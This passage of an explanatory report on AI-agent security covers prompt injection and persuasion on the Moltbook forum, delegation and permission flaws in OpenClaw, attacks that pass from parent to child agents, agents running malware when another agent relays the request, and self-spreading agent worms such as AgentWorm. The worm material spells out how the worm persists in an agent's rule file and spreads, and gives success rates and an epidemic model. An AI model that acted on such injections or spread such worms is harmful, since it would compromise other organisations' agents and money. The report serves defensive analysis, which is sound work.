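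The number of agents is also uncertain, because one agent can use several internet addresses and several agents can share one. Zenity Labs attributes the visits to agents but does not explain how it ruled out curious people or automated link checkers. It also does not know how many agents saw the posts, so it cannot calculate an attack success rate. The researchers regard their count as a minimum because most of their posts quickly disappeared from view.

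### Commands and persuasion

A command-like injection imitates an instruction the agent is supposed to obey. In one of the spam campaigns that 10a Labs found, spammers put requests for votes and follows inside fake system markings. Persuasion instead gives the agent misleading reasons to choose an action, such as a false impression that many others agree. A filter can search for fake markings and suspicious commands, but a persuasive post may contain neither.

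Before its live test, Zenity Labs compared the two approaches in a laboratory. It saved a copy of Moltbook's newest posts, replaced one with a test post, and had its own agents read the copy. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. They largely ignored simple injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that pushed hard for attention.

Posts worked better when they were written as a personal account of an investigation, asked open questions or discussed agents' settings. Zenity Labs suggests that agents responded to discussions of settings because their own instructions contain the same terms. It doesn't report how many trials it ran or how often each kind of post succeeded, so the size of the difference is unknown.

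The skill-selection experiment by Badhe and colleagues found a similar contrast. Invented ratings worked far better than direct orders, although choosing a skill is a different task from reading a forum. Those ratings are also the closest measured equivalent of false consensus among agents. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a Moltbook post that was written as if it were already popular and then attracted votes. Some agents recognised the trick and explained it in the comments. There was no comparison post, so agents might have voted for it anyway. In the live test with the planted link, one post received 35 votes, 14 of them from the researchers' accounts, but the researchers didn't publish a matching post without those 14 votes.

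Zhang, Mei and colleagues conclude that social manipulation was the most effective kind of attack, but their main evidence is the popularity of posts, measured by unreliable scores. The four highest-scoring posts urged agents to free themselves from human control or used similar rhetoric, and attack posts scored an average of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. However, the top post had 730,718 upvotes, while the highest number in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger and later collection was 7,858, which suggests that much of the early voting was artificial. A vote for a post about freedom also does not mean that an agent broke its safety rules.

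The evidence on other forms of persuasion is weaker still. SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports that the security firm Permiso found agents that claimed false authority, promoted cryptocurrency schemes or told other agents to delete their own accounts. 10a Labs classified excessive flattery as manipulative. Both findings concern what attackers wrote, and neither the Zenity Labs nor the Badhe experiment tested flattery.

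Prompt injections against Fable 5.1 succeeded more often when attackers had more attempts, which is some indirect evidence that persistence works on agents. Those tests do not show whether a model gives in when another agent keeps repeating a polite request. Agents on Moltbook did receive the same text again and again through its Hot list.

### How autonomous the agents were

People were behind many of the posts that made Moltbook famous, in which agents appeared to found religions and plot against humanity. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*, human users staged a widely shared post in which an agent seemed to call for a secret language.

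Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent will do so irregularly. Li used the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0. Intervals of one, one and ten hours also average four hours, but their CoV is above 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

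The 44-hour shutdown provided a check on the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so agents whose owners were paying attention should have returned first. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, a much higher share than in the data as a whole. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

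But irregular timing does not always mean a person is typing. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed the posts and comments of the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of their study. Timing was irregular in 99 of them, but the typical gap between actions was under four minutes and often under one. These accounts were probably running scripts that worked in bursts. Li also assumed that agents checked Moltbook every four hours or more, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues and Zenity Labs both give 30 minutes. Li's middle and upper groups therefore probably include automated accounts as well as people.

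Researchers agree more that the active population was much smaller than the 1.5 million registered accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found about 121,000 accounts that posted during a 40-day period. Of the accounts with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped before the last two days. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until Moltbook intervened. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or shared naming patterns, in 13.7% of agents.

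Most agents also did little that resembled conversation. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 59.6% of posts received no comments. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that overall activity still followed some of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention. Those patterns can arise without real conversation.

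For an organisation, the number of agents that read a hostile post and could act on it matters more than whether a person, a script or an agent wrote it. A script that only publishes spam does not follow instructions in other people's posts, and an owner who watches an agent closely may stop it in time. The sceptical evidence therefore lowers the likely number of victims on Moltbook. It is less reassuring for a company whose own agent checks the site unsupervised every half hour, since that agent can read a post and act on it without replying.

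### Moltbook after its sale to Meta

When Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, it said the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research division (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). The newsletter FutureParty reported that existing users could stay for now, but expected this to be temporary.

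The site was still running eight months later, according to Atlantico's *Quand les réseaux sociaux n'ont même plus besoin de nous* (6 November 2026). In the October revision of their study, De Marzo and colleagues analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected roughly a third as many posts by the day before the sale, so agents seem to have kept posting in large numbers.

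The measurements of hostile content all date from Moltbook's first weeks, before Meta bought the site, and cannot show whether it has since become safer. Meta now controls the server from which agents download their checklist, so a company that leaves its agent connected relies on Meta to keep those instructions safe.

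## How does trust pass from one agent to the next?

Trust passes along a chain when one agent acts on what another tells it without checking for itself. Belief in a claim, confidence in an identity, and permission to act can all be passed on this way. Problems arise when an agent treats one of these as proof of another, for example when it does whatever a message asks because it recognises the sender.

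### Belief, identity and permission

Suppose the freight company buys 40 tyres. The supplier's agent sends an €8,000 invoice to the company's purchasing agent, which passes it to a payment agent with access to the bank account. The payment is correct only if the tyres arrived, the invoice came from the supplier, and somebody with enough authority approved it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold:

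- The claim is false. The real supplier reports a full delivery and a manager approves the payment, but only 30 tyres arrived. The company pays for ten tyres it doesn't have.
- The sender is an impostor. All the tyres arrived and the manager approves the payment, but a thief using the supplier's account sent the invoice with different bank details. The company pays the thief.
- The permission is missing. The tyres arrived and the invoice is genuine, but the purchasing agent may approve only €5,000. The payment agent pays because its own limit is higher.

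The company needs a different check for each failure. Warehouse records would show that the tyres are missing, a call to the supplier would show that the new bank details are false, and enforcing the company's spending rules would stop the unauthorised payment. Verifying the sender's identity would help only against the thief.

Claims can also change as agents pass them on. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on simulated tasks such as deciding whether to pay a $100 expense claim. When the deciding agent received the same final text, the message's route made no large difference, defined as 10 percentage points or more, in any of 27 comparisons. When the agents in between could rewrite the message, the route sometimes mattered. In one setting, a change of route lowered the rate of unjustified actions by 33.3 points with GPT-5.4 and raised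 it by 6.7 points with Llama 4 Maverick. No large effect appeared in more than two of the four models, so the study does not show which routes are generally safest.

An agent may also drop the source of a claim. *XYEval* (2026) found that when users gave misleading advice, both models tested were more than twice as likely to present the suggestion as their own idea, in phrases such as "I think". If a purchasing agent did the same with a supplier's message, "the supplier says the tyres arrived" would become "the tyres arrived". The payment agent would receive the claim without any sign that it came from the supplier, which stands to receive the money.

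### Delegation and the intersection rule

Delegation means that one party has another act on its behalf. Under a safe rule, a delegated request carries only the permissions that every party in the chain holds. If P₁ to Pₙ are the parties' sets of permissions:

permissions of the request = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the part the sets have in common. Adding another agent to the chain can therefore reduce what a request may do but never increase it. Suppose a manager at the freight company tells the purchasing agent to buy tyres, and the purchasing agent asks the payment agent to pay for them.

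| Party | May pay | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Any approved supplier | €20,000 |
| Purchasing agent | Approved tyre and fuel suppliers | €5,000 |
| Payment agent | Any bank account | €50,000 |
| Request that passes through all three | Approved tyre and fuel suppliers | €5,000 |

The payment agent should refuse the €8,000 invoice and refer it to the manager. If the manager then approves it directly, the purchasing agent is no longer part of the chain, and the limit rises to €20,000.

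The supplier's agent has no permission to spend the freight company's money. If it were a party to the payment request, the intersection of the parties' permissions would be empty and the payment would be blocked, as it should be. The supplier's invoice should serve only as evidence, and somebody inside the company should start the payment request. This protection fails if the purchasing agent copies "pay this today" from the invoice and sends it on as its own request.

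The last agent in a chain often uses its own permissions, which makes it a confused deputy. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in the usual hierarchy of agents, subagents carry out instructions from the agent above them without independently verifying them. A payment agent built this way would pay any invoice up to €50,000 to any account.

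Applying the intersection rule strictly can also block legitimate work. An employee may need a payslip from a payroll database that they have no right to open. The company can solve this by defining a narrower permission, such as "issue this employee's own payslip", and granting it to both the employee and the payroll agent. Defining many such permissions takes more work than granting broad access.

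The rule also depends on information that agents might not pass on. If the payment agent receives only an amount and an account number, it can't tell who started the request or which limits applied to them.

### Permissions that get lost or outlive their withdrawal

The security firm Trail of Bits found this kind of gap when it audited the OpenClaw framework under a programme it runs with OpenAI. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme as pairing the firm's engineers with open-source maintainers and new AI models to find and fix flaws. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own recap, reports 24 confirmed flaws, none of them critical. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and six low.

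The auditors repeatedly found that permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent's request took several steps. At the freight company, such a flaw might let a carrier's question start with a guest's permissions but trigger a second task that runs with the owner's. The auditors also found cases in which OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used another. In addition, the same entity could have several internal names, so a rule attached to one name might not apply under another.

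Withdrawing a permission also caused trouble. If an agent checks permissions only when a task begins, a later withdrawal has no effect on tasks already running. Suppose the payment agent starts on 200 invoices at 10 p.m. and the manager cancels its authority at 10:30. It will keep paying until morning unless it checks again before each payment. Permissions that expire quickly also limit the damage. If the agent had to renew its permission every ten minutes, it could keep paying for at most ten minutes after the manager cancelled it.

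A related flaw in ClawHub let a person who had published a skill for an organisation transfer, delete or restore it after losing their privileges there, according to the vulnerability listing stack.watch. Whoever received a transferred skill also received its trusted name and history. ClawHub deployed a fix on 11 September 2026.

According to ClawBeat, OpenClaw fixed every flaw from the audit that it considered actionable and included the fixes in its latest stable releases, which organisations still have to install. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how secure OpenClaw is now, because the number depends on how much code the auditors examined and how closely.

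### What child agents inherit

An agent (the parent) can also create other agents (subagents, or children) to share its work. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studied what passes from parent to child in OpenClaw. A child received the parent's operating rules and tool notes, and could fall back on the parent's stored logins. Children that held their own conversations also received the parent's chat history. By default, a child could use every tool except four for managing sessions, whatever its task.

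The researchers tested four consequences on a release they identify as OpenClaw version 3.13. They mostly kept the default settings but switched on command-line access.

| Test | Result | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent learned to read out a certain file whenever it saw a keyword, then created a child to tell jokes about history | The child also read out the file when it saw the keyword | A limit on inherited memory |
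| A child received instructions to run a disguised program | It ran the program and set it to start at every login | A limit on the child's tools |
| A child changed a shared file while the main agent was checking it | The main agent recorded the file as safe after the child had marked it as compromised | A warning that the file had changed |
| A child received an instruction to stop another child | It stopped the other child in the middle of its task | A rule that only the parent or the main agent may stop a child |

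All four attacks also worked with models from five other developers, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2. Cai and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the framework, so changing the model would not fix it. The tests support that conclusion for OpenClaw, but they don't show how often a real attacker would succeed, because the researchers gave the instructions themselves and report no success rates.

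Inheritance makes it harder to clean up after an attack. A child's memory is copied from the parent's at the moment of creation, and later corrections to the parent don't reach it. If the freight company removes a hostile instruction from its main agent, any child created before the removal may still follow it, so the company has to stop the children too.

Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each child agent with instructions for its role instead of a full copy of the parent's context. They also lack the long-running children that could stop others. These differences remove some of the risk, but neither framework enforces a list of permitted tools for each role. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the frameworks having fewer features, so it may disappear as they gain more.

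The researchers propose a registry that fixes each child's permissions at creation and checks every tool call against them. The registry would apply the intersection rule to each new generation, so a parent could not grant a permission it lacks. Children would also learn from a shared log when the parent had withdrawn part of its memory. The researchers explain how these measures would stop the four attacks but report no tests of them. The security company CertiK likewise recommends that OpenClaw enforce fixed privileges for every process an agent starts.

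### Do agents accept from a peer what they refuse from a user?

Some agents trust other agents, although the best-known experiment shows this less clearly than it claims. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tried three ways to make agents install malware, using 18 models that were current in July 2025.

| Source of the malicious request | Models that ran the malware at least once |
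|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden text in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

In the third test, one agent read the document with the hidden text but had no command line. It passed the command to a second agent that had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had resisted the hidden text when they read it themselves, but ran the malware when the request came from another agent. Llama 4 had also resisted the user's prompt.

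The paper concludes that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. But the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and it saw the command without the suspicious text around it. To isolate trust in other agents, the researchers would have needed to test the same agent with that bare command from a person. The result may instead show that dividing a task between agents removes the context a model needs to recognise an attack, which would still be dangerous for companies whose agents divide work this way.

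Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the attack on each model, up to three times per version, and classed a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once. So the figure of 18 out of 18 also doesn't mean that every request succeeded.

Newer models respond to their peers in different ways. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents impossible tasks and tested whether they would cross a protected boundary. In some trials, the agents learned that another agent had already crossed it. OpenAI's Sol made no forbidden edit whether or not it learned this. Anthropic's Fable also responded the same way with or without a peer's example. Gemini often treated news of another agent's unpunished violation as a trap or a prompt injection. These trials tested the influence of an example, which may differ from that of a direct request.

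Agents can also learn to distrust a peer. In the repeated negotiation games of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents voted for a hostile participant's proposals 15.0% to 28.2% of the time, compared with 47.7% to 60.4% for honest proposals. But under one method of assessing trust, most of a Gemini model's low-trust votes concerned honest participants who bargained hard.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that most models could use past interactions to identify the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. On a harder set, leading models scored above 85%, while two small models scored 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% by chance.

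An agent's ability to judge whether to trust another depends on having a relevant history of its behaviour. In a shared ecosystem, a new account has no history, and a thief who takes over an old account inherits its good record. A year of accurate delivery dates from a supplier's agent is also no evidence that a sudden change of bank details is genuine.

### What a signed description proves

Agents with different owners need a way to find and identify each other. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for doing this. Google introduced it in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, provider and network address, the tasks it offers, and the login methods it accepts. Another agent reads the card, obtains a credential through one of those methods, and sends the credential with its requests.

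A provider can sign its agent card with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. This would expose an impostor who copied the tyre supplier's card and replaced the network address.

The signature does not prove that the key belongs to the tyre supplier, so the freight company needs a separate, trustworthy way to link the two. Even with that link, the description may be inaccurate, because a dishonest supplier can sign a false one. Someone may also have compromised the agent since the description was signed. Nor does the signature give the agent any right to order a payment.

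Identity checks can also fail because of software errors. According to an advisory listed by GitLab, OpenClaw could check its list of permitted Telegram users against usernames, which people can change and others can reuse, instead of permanent account numbers. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, records another flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.18 that let a program on the same machine with access to the gateway forge identity information and pass as the agent's operator.

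A signature can offer more protection if it covers a specific approval. In the system that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tool carried out a protected action only if the approval named that action and its object, was recent, and had valid signatures from enough authorised parties. The paper defines the authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a false approval accepted. The authority cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires any two of three signers.

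Signatures made some agents more willing to act but did not help them tell true claims from false ones. When a claim was false, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often with signed delegation than with an unsigned claim. The increase was similar when the claim was true, as expected, because the agent saw the same message in both cases and had no access to the facts. The signed version combined proof of identity with a grant of authority, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the increase.

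Some models also tried to act on invalid approvals. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool blocked every attempt because it checked the signatures with an ordinary program rather than relying on the model's judgement. The check would still accept a false approval if enough of the signers were compromised. For the freight company, it could stop an unauthorised payment but not detect that ten tyres were missing.

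### Long chains and shared failures

Even fairly reliable agents can form an unreliable chain. Suppose each of five agents handles a message correctly 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, meaning that one agent's failure does not change the chance of another's, the probability that all five succeed is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%

With ten agents, the chain's success rate falls to about 60%. For a chain of five to succeed 95% of the time, each agent would have to be about 99% reliable.

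Agents built on the same model are unlikely to fail independently. They learned the same habits in training, so a message that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Agents from the same company may also share instructions, skills and data. At the extreme, all five agents would fail on exactly the same messages.

| Outcome for five agents, each 95% reliable | Independent failures | Identical failures |
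|---|---|---|
| All five handle the message correctly | 77% | 95% |
| All five handle it wrongly | About 1 in 3.2 million | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

Shared failures therefore raise a chain's chance of success when every agent has to complete its own step correctly, because the errors fall on the same messages. But when the agents check each other's work and any one of them can stop a mistake, shared failures remove most of the benefit of having several agents. If only 1% of messages misled every copy of a model, all five checks would fail together at least 1% of the time, 32,000 times the rate calculated for independent agents.

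An attacker can practise on a private copy of the model and send only a message that works, so the average reliability of 95% no longer describes the messages the company receives. Requiring two signatures may also give less protection than it appears to. If two agents on the same model each hold a key, one lie may persuade both to sign, without the attacker having to steal either key.

*The Troy Moment* fits this pattern, since Fable and Sol each behaved consistently from trial to trial, with or without a peer's example. A second copy of either model would probably have made the same choice as the first. The gap between Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 5 on invalid approvals suggests that using a different model can help.

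Different models still share some weaknesses. Lupinacci and colleagues tested 18 models with the same six prompts, and 17 gave in to a direct request at least once. Cai and colleagues' attacks worked across models because the framework lacked the necessary checks. A simple program that compares an invoice with the €5,000 limit is a more independent safeguard than another agent, because no wording in the invoice can change the limit it applies.

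## Could a compromise spread by itself from agent to agent?

In laboratory tests, an infected agent has passed an attack to a second agent, which passed it to a third, without further help from the attacker. No such outbreak is known among agents in ordinary use. Self-spreading malware does circulate in the software packages that developers and agents install, but it spreads by using stolen credentials and doesn't have to persuade a model.

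### From Morris II to AgentWorm

A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next without a person's help. The Morris worm did this on the early internet in 1988. In 2024, researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit demonstrated an AI worm named Morris II after it. They tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, according to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*.

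Morris II attacked email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when writing replies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hostile email containing text meant to override the assistant's rules, an instruction to repeat the whole text in the reply, and a harmful task. The recipient's assistant could then store the reply and repeat the process. In a test with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, about one in five messages generated in one configuration compromised a new assistant. The attack didn't require anyone to open an attachment, but it worked only if the assistant automatically stored the email, retrieved it later and used it in a reply.

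Other researchers extended the idea to agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises Prompt Infection, which passes between agents that work in the same system. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) covers AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

AgentWorm is a self-spreading attack that Zhang and colleagues ran against OpenClaw. Unlike Morris II, it rewrites the agent's standing instructions, so it survives a restart and can use all the agent's tools.

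### How AgentWorm spreads

Suppose a carrier in the freight company's group chat is honest, but its agent is infected. The worm would reach the freight company's agent in three phases:

1. **Persistence:** the carrier's agent persuades the company's agent to add the worm to its own file of operating rules. One entry contains the payload, which is the harmful task. Another tells the agent to pass the worm on.
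2. **Execution:** when the next session starts, the framework loads the file and the agent carries out the payload.
3. **Propagation:** as it goes about its normal work in shared channels, the company's agent sends the worm to other agents.

The infected agent can deliver the worm by sharing a link to a web page with the hostile instructions, recommending a malicious skill whose setup steps change the file, or sending the text in a direct message. If it uses a direct message, it also asks the victim to paste back the updated file so that it can correct any copying errors.

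Zhang and colleagues ran several copies of OpenClaw on one machine, connected only by a simulated message service. They tested each of the three routes with each of three payloads. One payload collected information about the host machine, one wasted computing power, and one fetched further orders from the attacker's page. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The researchers infected the first agent themselves and then let the agents interact. An infected agent had up to three attempts at each victim, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt.

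A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked. To check propagation, the researchers gave the newly infected agent a routine request in a fresh channel and looked for the worm in its reply.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
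| Nemotron 3 Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The 63% success rate counts up to three conversations, so it overstates the danger of a single message. On the first attempt, success averaged 46%, ranging from 22% for Kimi-K2.5 to 62% for MiniMax-M2.5. Further attempts raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 54% to 78%, but GLM-5's only from 48% to 56%. Repeated requests can therefore succeed with some models after the first one fails, which the studies of Moltbook could not establish.

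Skills were the most successful route overall. The contrast was clearest in GLM-5, which resisted most web pages and direct messages but almost always followed a skill. However, Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the test, so the 82% probably leaves out the chance that ClawHub would block the skill or that an agent would decline to install it.

The paper's results contradict its further conclusion that success depends entirely on the route, not the payload. The payload that collected information succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 57% for the one that fetched orders. When GLM-5 received the worm by direct message, those rates were 62% and 16%. The worm's instructions evidently affected how at least some models responded.

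### Carriers that show no symptoms

An agent can spread the worm without running its payload. Kimi-K2.5 stored the worm in 65% of trials and spread it in 55%, but ran the payload in only 48%. It often accepted the change to its operating rules and then refused the suspicious command after the restart. It still followed the instruction to spread the worm, which was a separate entry in the same file.

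Zhang and colleagues call these agents asymptomatic carriers. We can estimate how common they are from the published rates if we assume that every agent that spread the worm had first stored it. Kimi-K2.5 spread the worm in 55% of its trials and completed all three phases in 40%, so in 15% of trials it spread the worm without running the payload. Across all five models, the agent spread the worm in about 73% of trials, compared with the headline rate of 63%.

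The freight company would find it hard to notice that its agent was a carrier, because its server would run no strange programs and lose no files while the agent infected business partners. Blocking dangerous commands alone would stop the payload but not the spread.

### How far the worm travels

The main trials measured a single hop from one agent to the next. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues started 90 chains and followed each for up to five hops.

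| Route | Average chain length | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

A skill or web page stays the same however many agents recommend it. When a worm spreads through direct messages, the model has to write it out each time, and small changes accumulate. For example, an order from a coordinator might turn into a suggestion from a colleague, which later agents are less likely to follow.

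The two routes that spread a compromise furthest depend on every infected agent pointing to the same skill or page. If ClawHub removed the skill, the agents would be recommending something that no longer existed. But they would still be infected, and the attacker could send a new address to those with the payload that fetches orders. Direct messages don't depend on a shared skill or page, so only the agents' owners or the channels' operators could stop them.

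Once stored, the worm's text survived in all 90 of the restart trials described earlier. But the chain and restart tests used only the study's default model, MiniMax-M2.5, which was the easiest to infect. Chains would probably be shorter among agents running on Kimi-K2.5.

The worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model and the skill route. That 91% is a fairer comparison than the overall 63%. The worm spread less well on Hermes for two reasons. Hermes scans skills at installation, which blocked the original payloads every time, although adapted versions passed. It also loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it, so the worm had to wait for a suitable conversation.

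Hermes's resistance to the other routes is unknown. The researchers excluded web pages because Hermes refuses to open addresses on a private network, and their isolated laboratory had only private addresses. A real attacker could use a public page. The researchers had to adapt the worm to Hermes by hand, but *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) presents an automated way to find where a worm's text could take hold in different frameworks. Using several frameworks may therefore slow a worm without stopping it.

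### The epidemic model

Zhang and colleagues used these success rates to project how the worm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. In earlier work on epidemic models of malware, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes, Kephart and White showed that a computer virus persists only above a threshold that depends on how often machines make contact and how quickly people clean them.

In the AgentWorm model, each agent meets *k* others per interaction cycle, the worm succeeds in a share *s* of those meetings, and owners clean a share γ of infected agents per cycle. A cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

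Before any clean-up, each infected agent adds k × s new infections per cycle, so the number of infected agents is multiplied by 1 + k × s. After a round of clean-up, a share 1 − γ of infections remains. Logarithms convert both into continuous rates:

βc = ln(1 + k × s)

γc = −ln(1 − γ)

If *i* is the infected share of all agents, its rate of change is:

βc × i × (1 − i) − γc × i

The factor (1 − i) is there because meeting an agent that already has the worm adds no new infection. The infected share stops changing when new infections equal clean-ups, which gives:

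equilibrium share = 1 − γc/βc

With five contacts per cycle and a success rate of 0.63, the infection rate βc is ln(4.15), or about 1.42. If owners clean 5% of infections per cycle, the clean-up rate γc is about 0.051, and the share of agents infected at equilibrium is 1 − 0.051/1.42, or about 96%. If they clean 50%, γc is about 0.69 and the equilibrium share is about 51%. With one contact per cycle and the same 50% clean-up, the worm dies out because βc falls to ln(1.63), or about 0.49, which is below γc.

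The same formula shows what would happen with a less successful worm.

| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Infected at 5% clean-up | Infected at 50% clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 96% | 51% |
| 2 | 63% | 94% | 15% |
| 1 | 63% | 90% | None |
| 5 | 10% | 87% | None |
| 5 | 1% | None | None |

The worm persists if k × s is greater than γ/(1 − γ). With five contacts, the success rate would have to fall below about 1.1% for the worm to disappear if clean-up is 5%, but only below 20% if clean-up is 50%. Models that are moderately better at resisting the worm would therefore help little where owners rarely check their agents, but could end an outbreak where owners react quickly.

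### Whether the projection is realistic

The formula gives a forecast only if its inputs describe real agents, and several are guesses. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per cycle without measuring the rate, and they call that choice conservative. They project that a worm among agents on MiniMax-M2.5 would approach its equilibrium in seven or eight cycles, but they don't say how long a cycle lasts, so this could take an afternoon or two months.

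The model also assumes uniform mixing, in which every agent is equally likely to meet any other. The freight company's agent talks to the same three carriers every week, and once they are infected, it has no new agents to infect. Such small, closed groups slow a worm down. A busy public channel speeds it up because one agent can reach thousands. But agents on Moltbook rarely replied to each other's comments, so a worm that needs several turns of conversation would have difficulty spreading there.

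Clean-up is probably too weak in the model, because a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before. A real owner who finds a worm is likely to change the agent's settings or disconnect it. News of an outbreak would also prompt other owners to check their agents, and ClawHub could remove the skill for everyone at once. The model leaves out these responses because it keeps the clean-up rate and the success rate fixed.

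One simplification, however, makes the model underestimate the infected share. The model uses the 63% of trials in which all three phases succeeded, although a carrier spreads the worm without running its payload. Using the estimated 73% for spreading alone raises the infected share from 51% to 55% at 50% clean-up, but barely changes it at 5% clean-up.

Zhang and colleagues state several limits of their tests. Their attack messages followed fixed templates, and they did not test which features of the wording mattered, so the success rates could be too high or too low for a given model. Real channels carry other messages that distract from the worm, and some platforms would shorten or filter it. People in a chat might notice an odd request to change an agent's configuration. Some owners have also turned on protections that are off by default, although the paper's survey of public configuration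 files suggests that few have. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop than in their tests.

Another limit is that all five models date from early 2026 or before, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI says that training against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection by a factor of six. If AgentWorm's success rate fell by the same factor, it would drop to about 10%, but this is only an illustration because OpenAI's test did not involve worms.

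Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested a wider range of models with a different kind of contagion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to persuade others to adopt it. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one had standing instructions to spread an idea. The researchers refined those instructions over many rounds to make them more contagious. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

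The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents on DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A harmless devotion to whales spread among the Haiku agents, which started their own whale project. When the infected agent could reach only one other agent, ideas seldom spread beyond that second agent. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now.

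Their result is more reassuring than AgentWorm's, partly because an agent can recognise an ideology more easily than a false setup instruction. But an agent that resists a harmful ideology may still follow a disguised command. The choice of model also matters, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was vulnerable in both studies.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in simulations, GPT-Red found injections that made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into an email, a file or a Slack message. The Slack example used GPT-5.5, and the email and file examples used research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini. Each example involved only one agent, so OpenAI did not show the copied injection compromising a second. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and has added resistance to self-copying injections to its models' training.

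### What has happened outside laboratories

There is no public record of a worm like AgentWorm infecting real companies' agents. The closest evidence from a live platform is Zenity Labs' experiment with a planted link on Moltbook. Opening a link is the first step of AgentWorm's web route, but the experiment did not test the later steps.

The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a large outbreak. A worm that had infected most of 40,000 agents would have left its text in many chats and posts, where somebody would probably have recognised it. A small outbreak could more easily escape notice, especially if the agents were carriers or the companies did not disclose it.

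#### The agent that hijacked exposed models

In October 2026, the security company Symantec published a report whose finding was narrower than TechRadar's summary of it. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the TechRadar summary, said that a malicious agent was "recruiting other agents", which made the report seem to describe something close to an agent worm.

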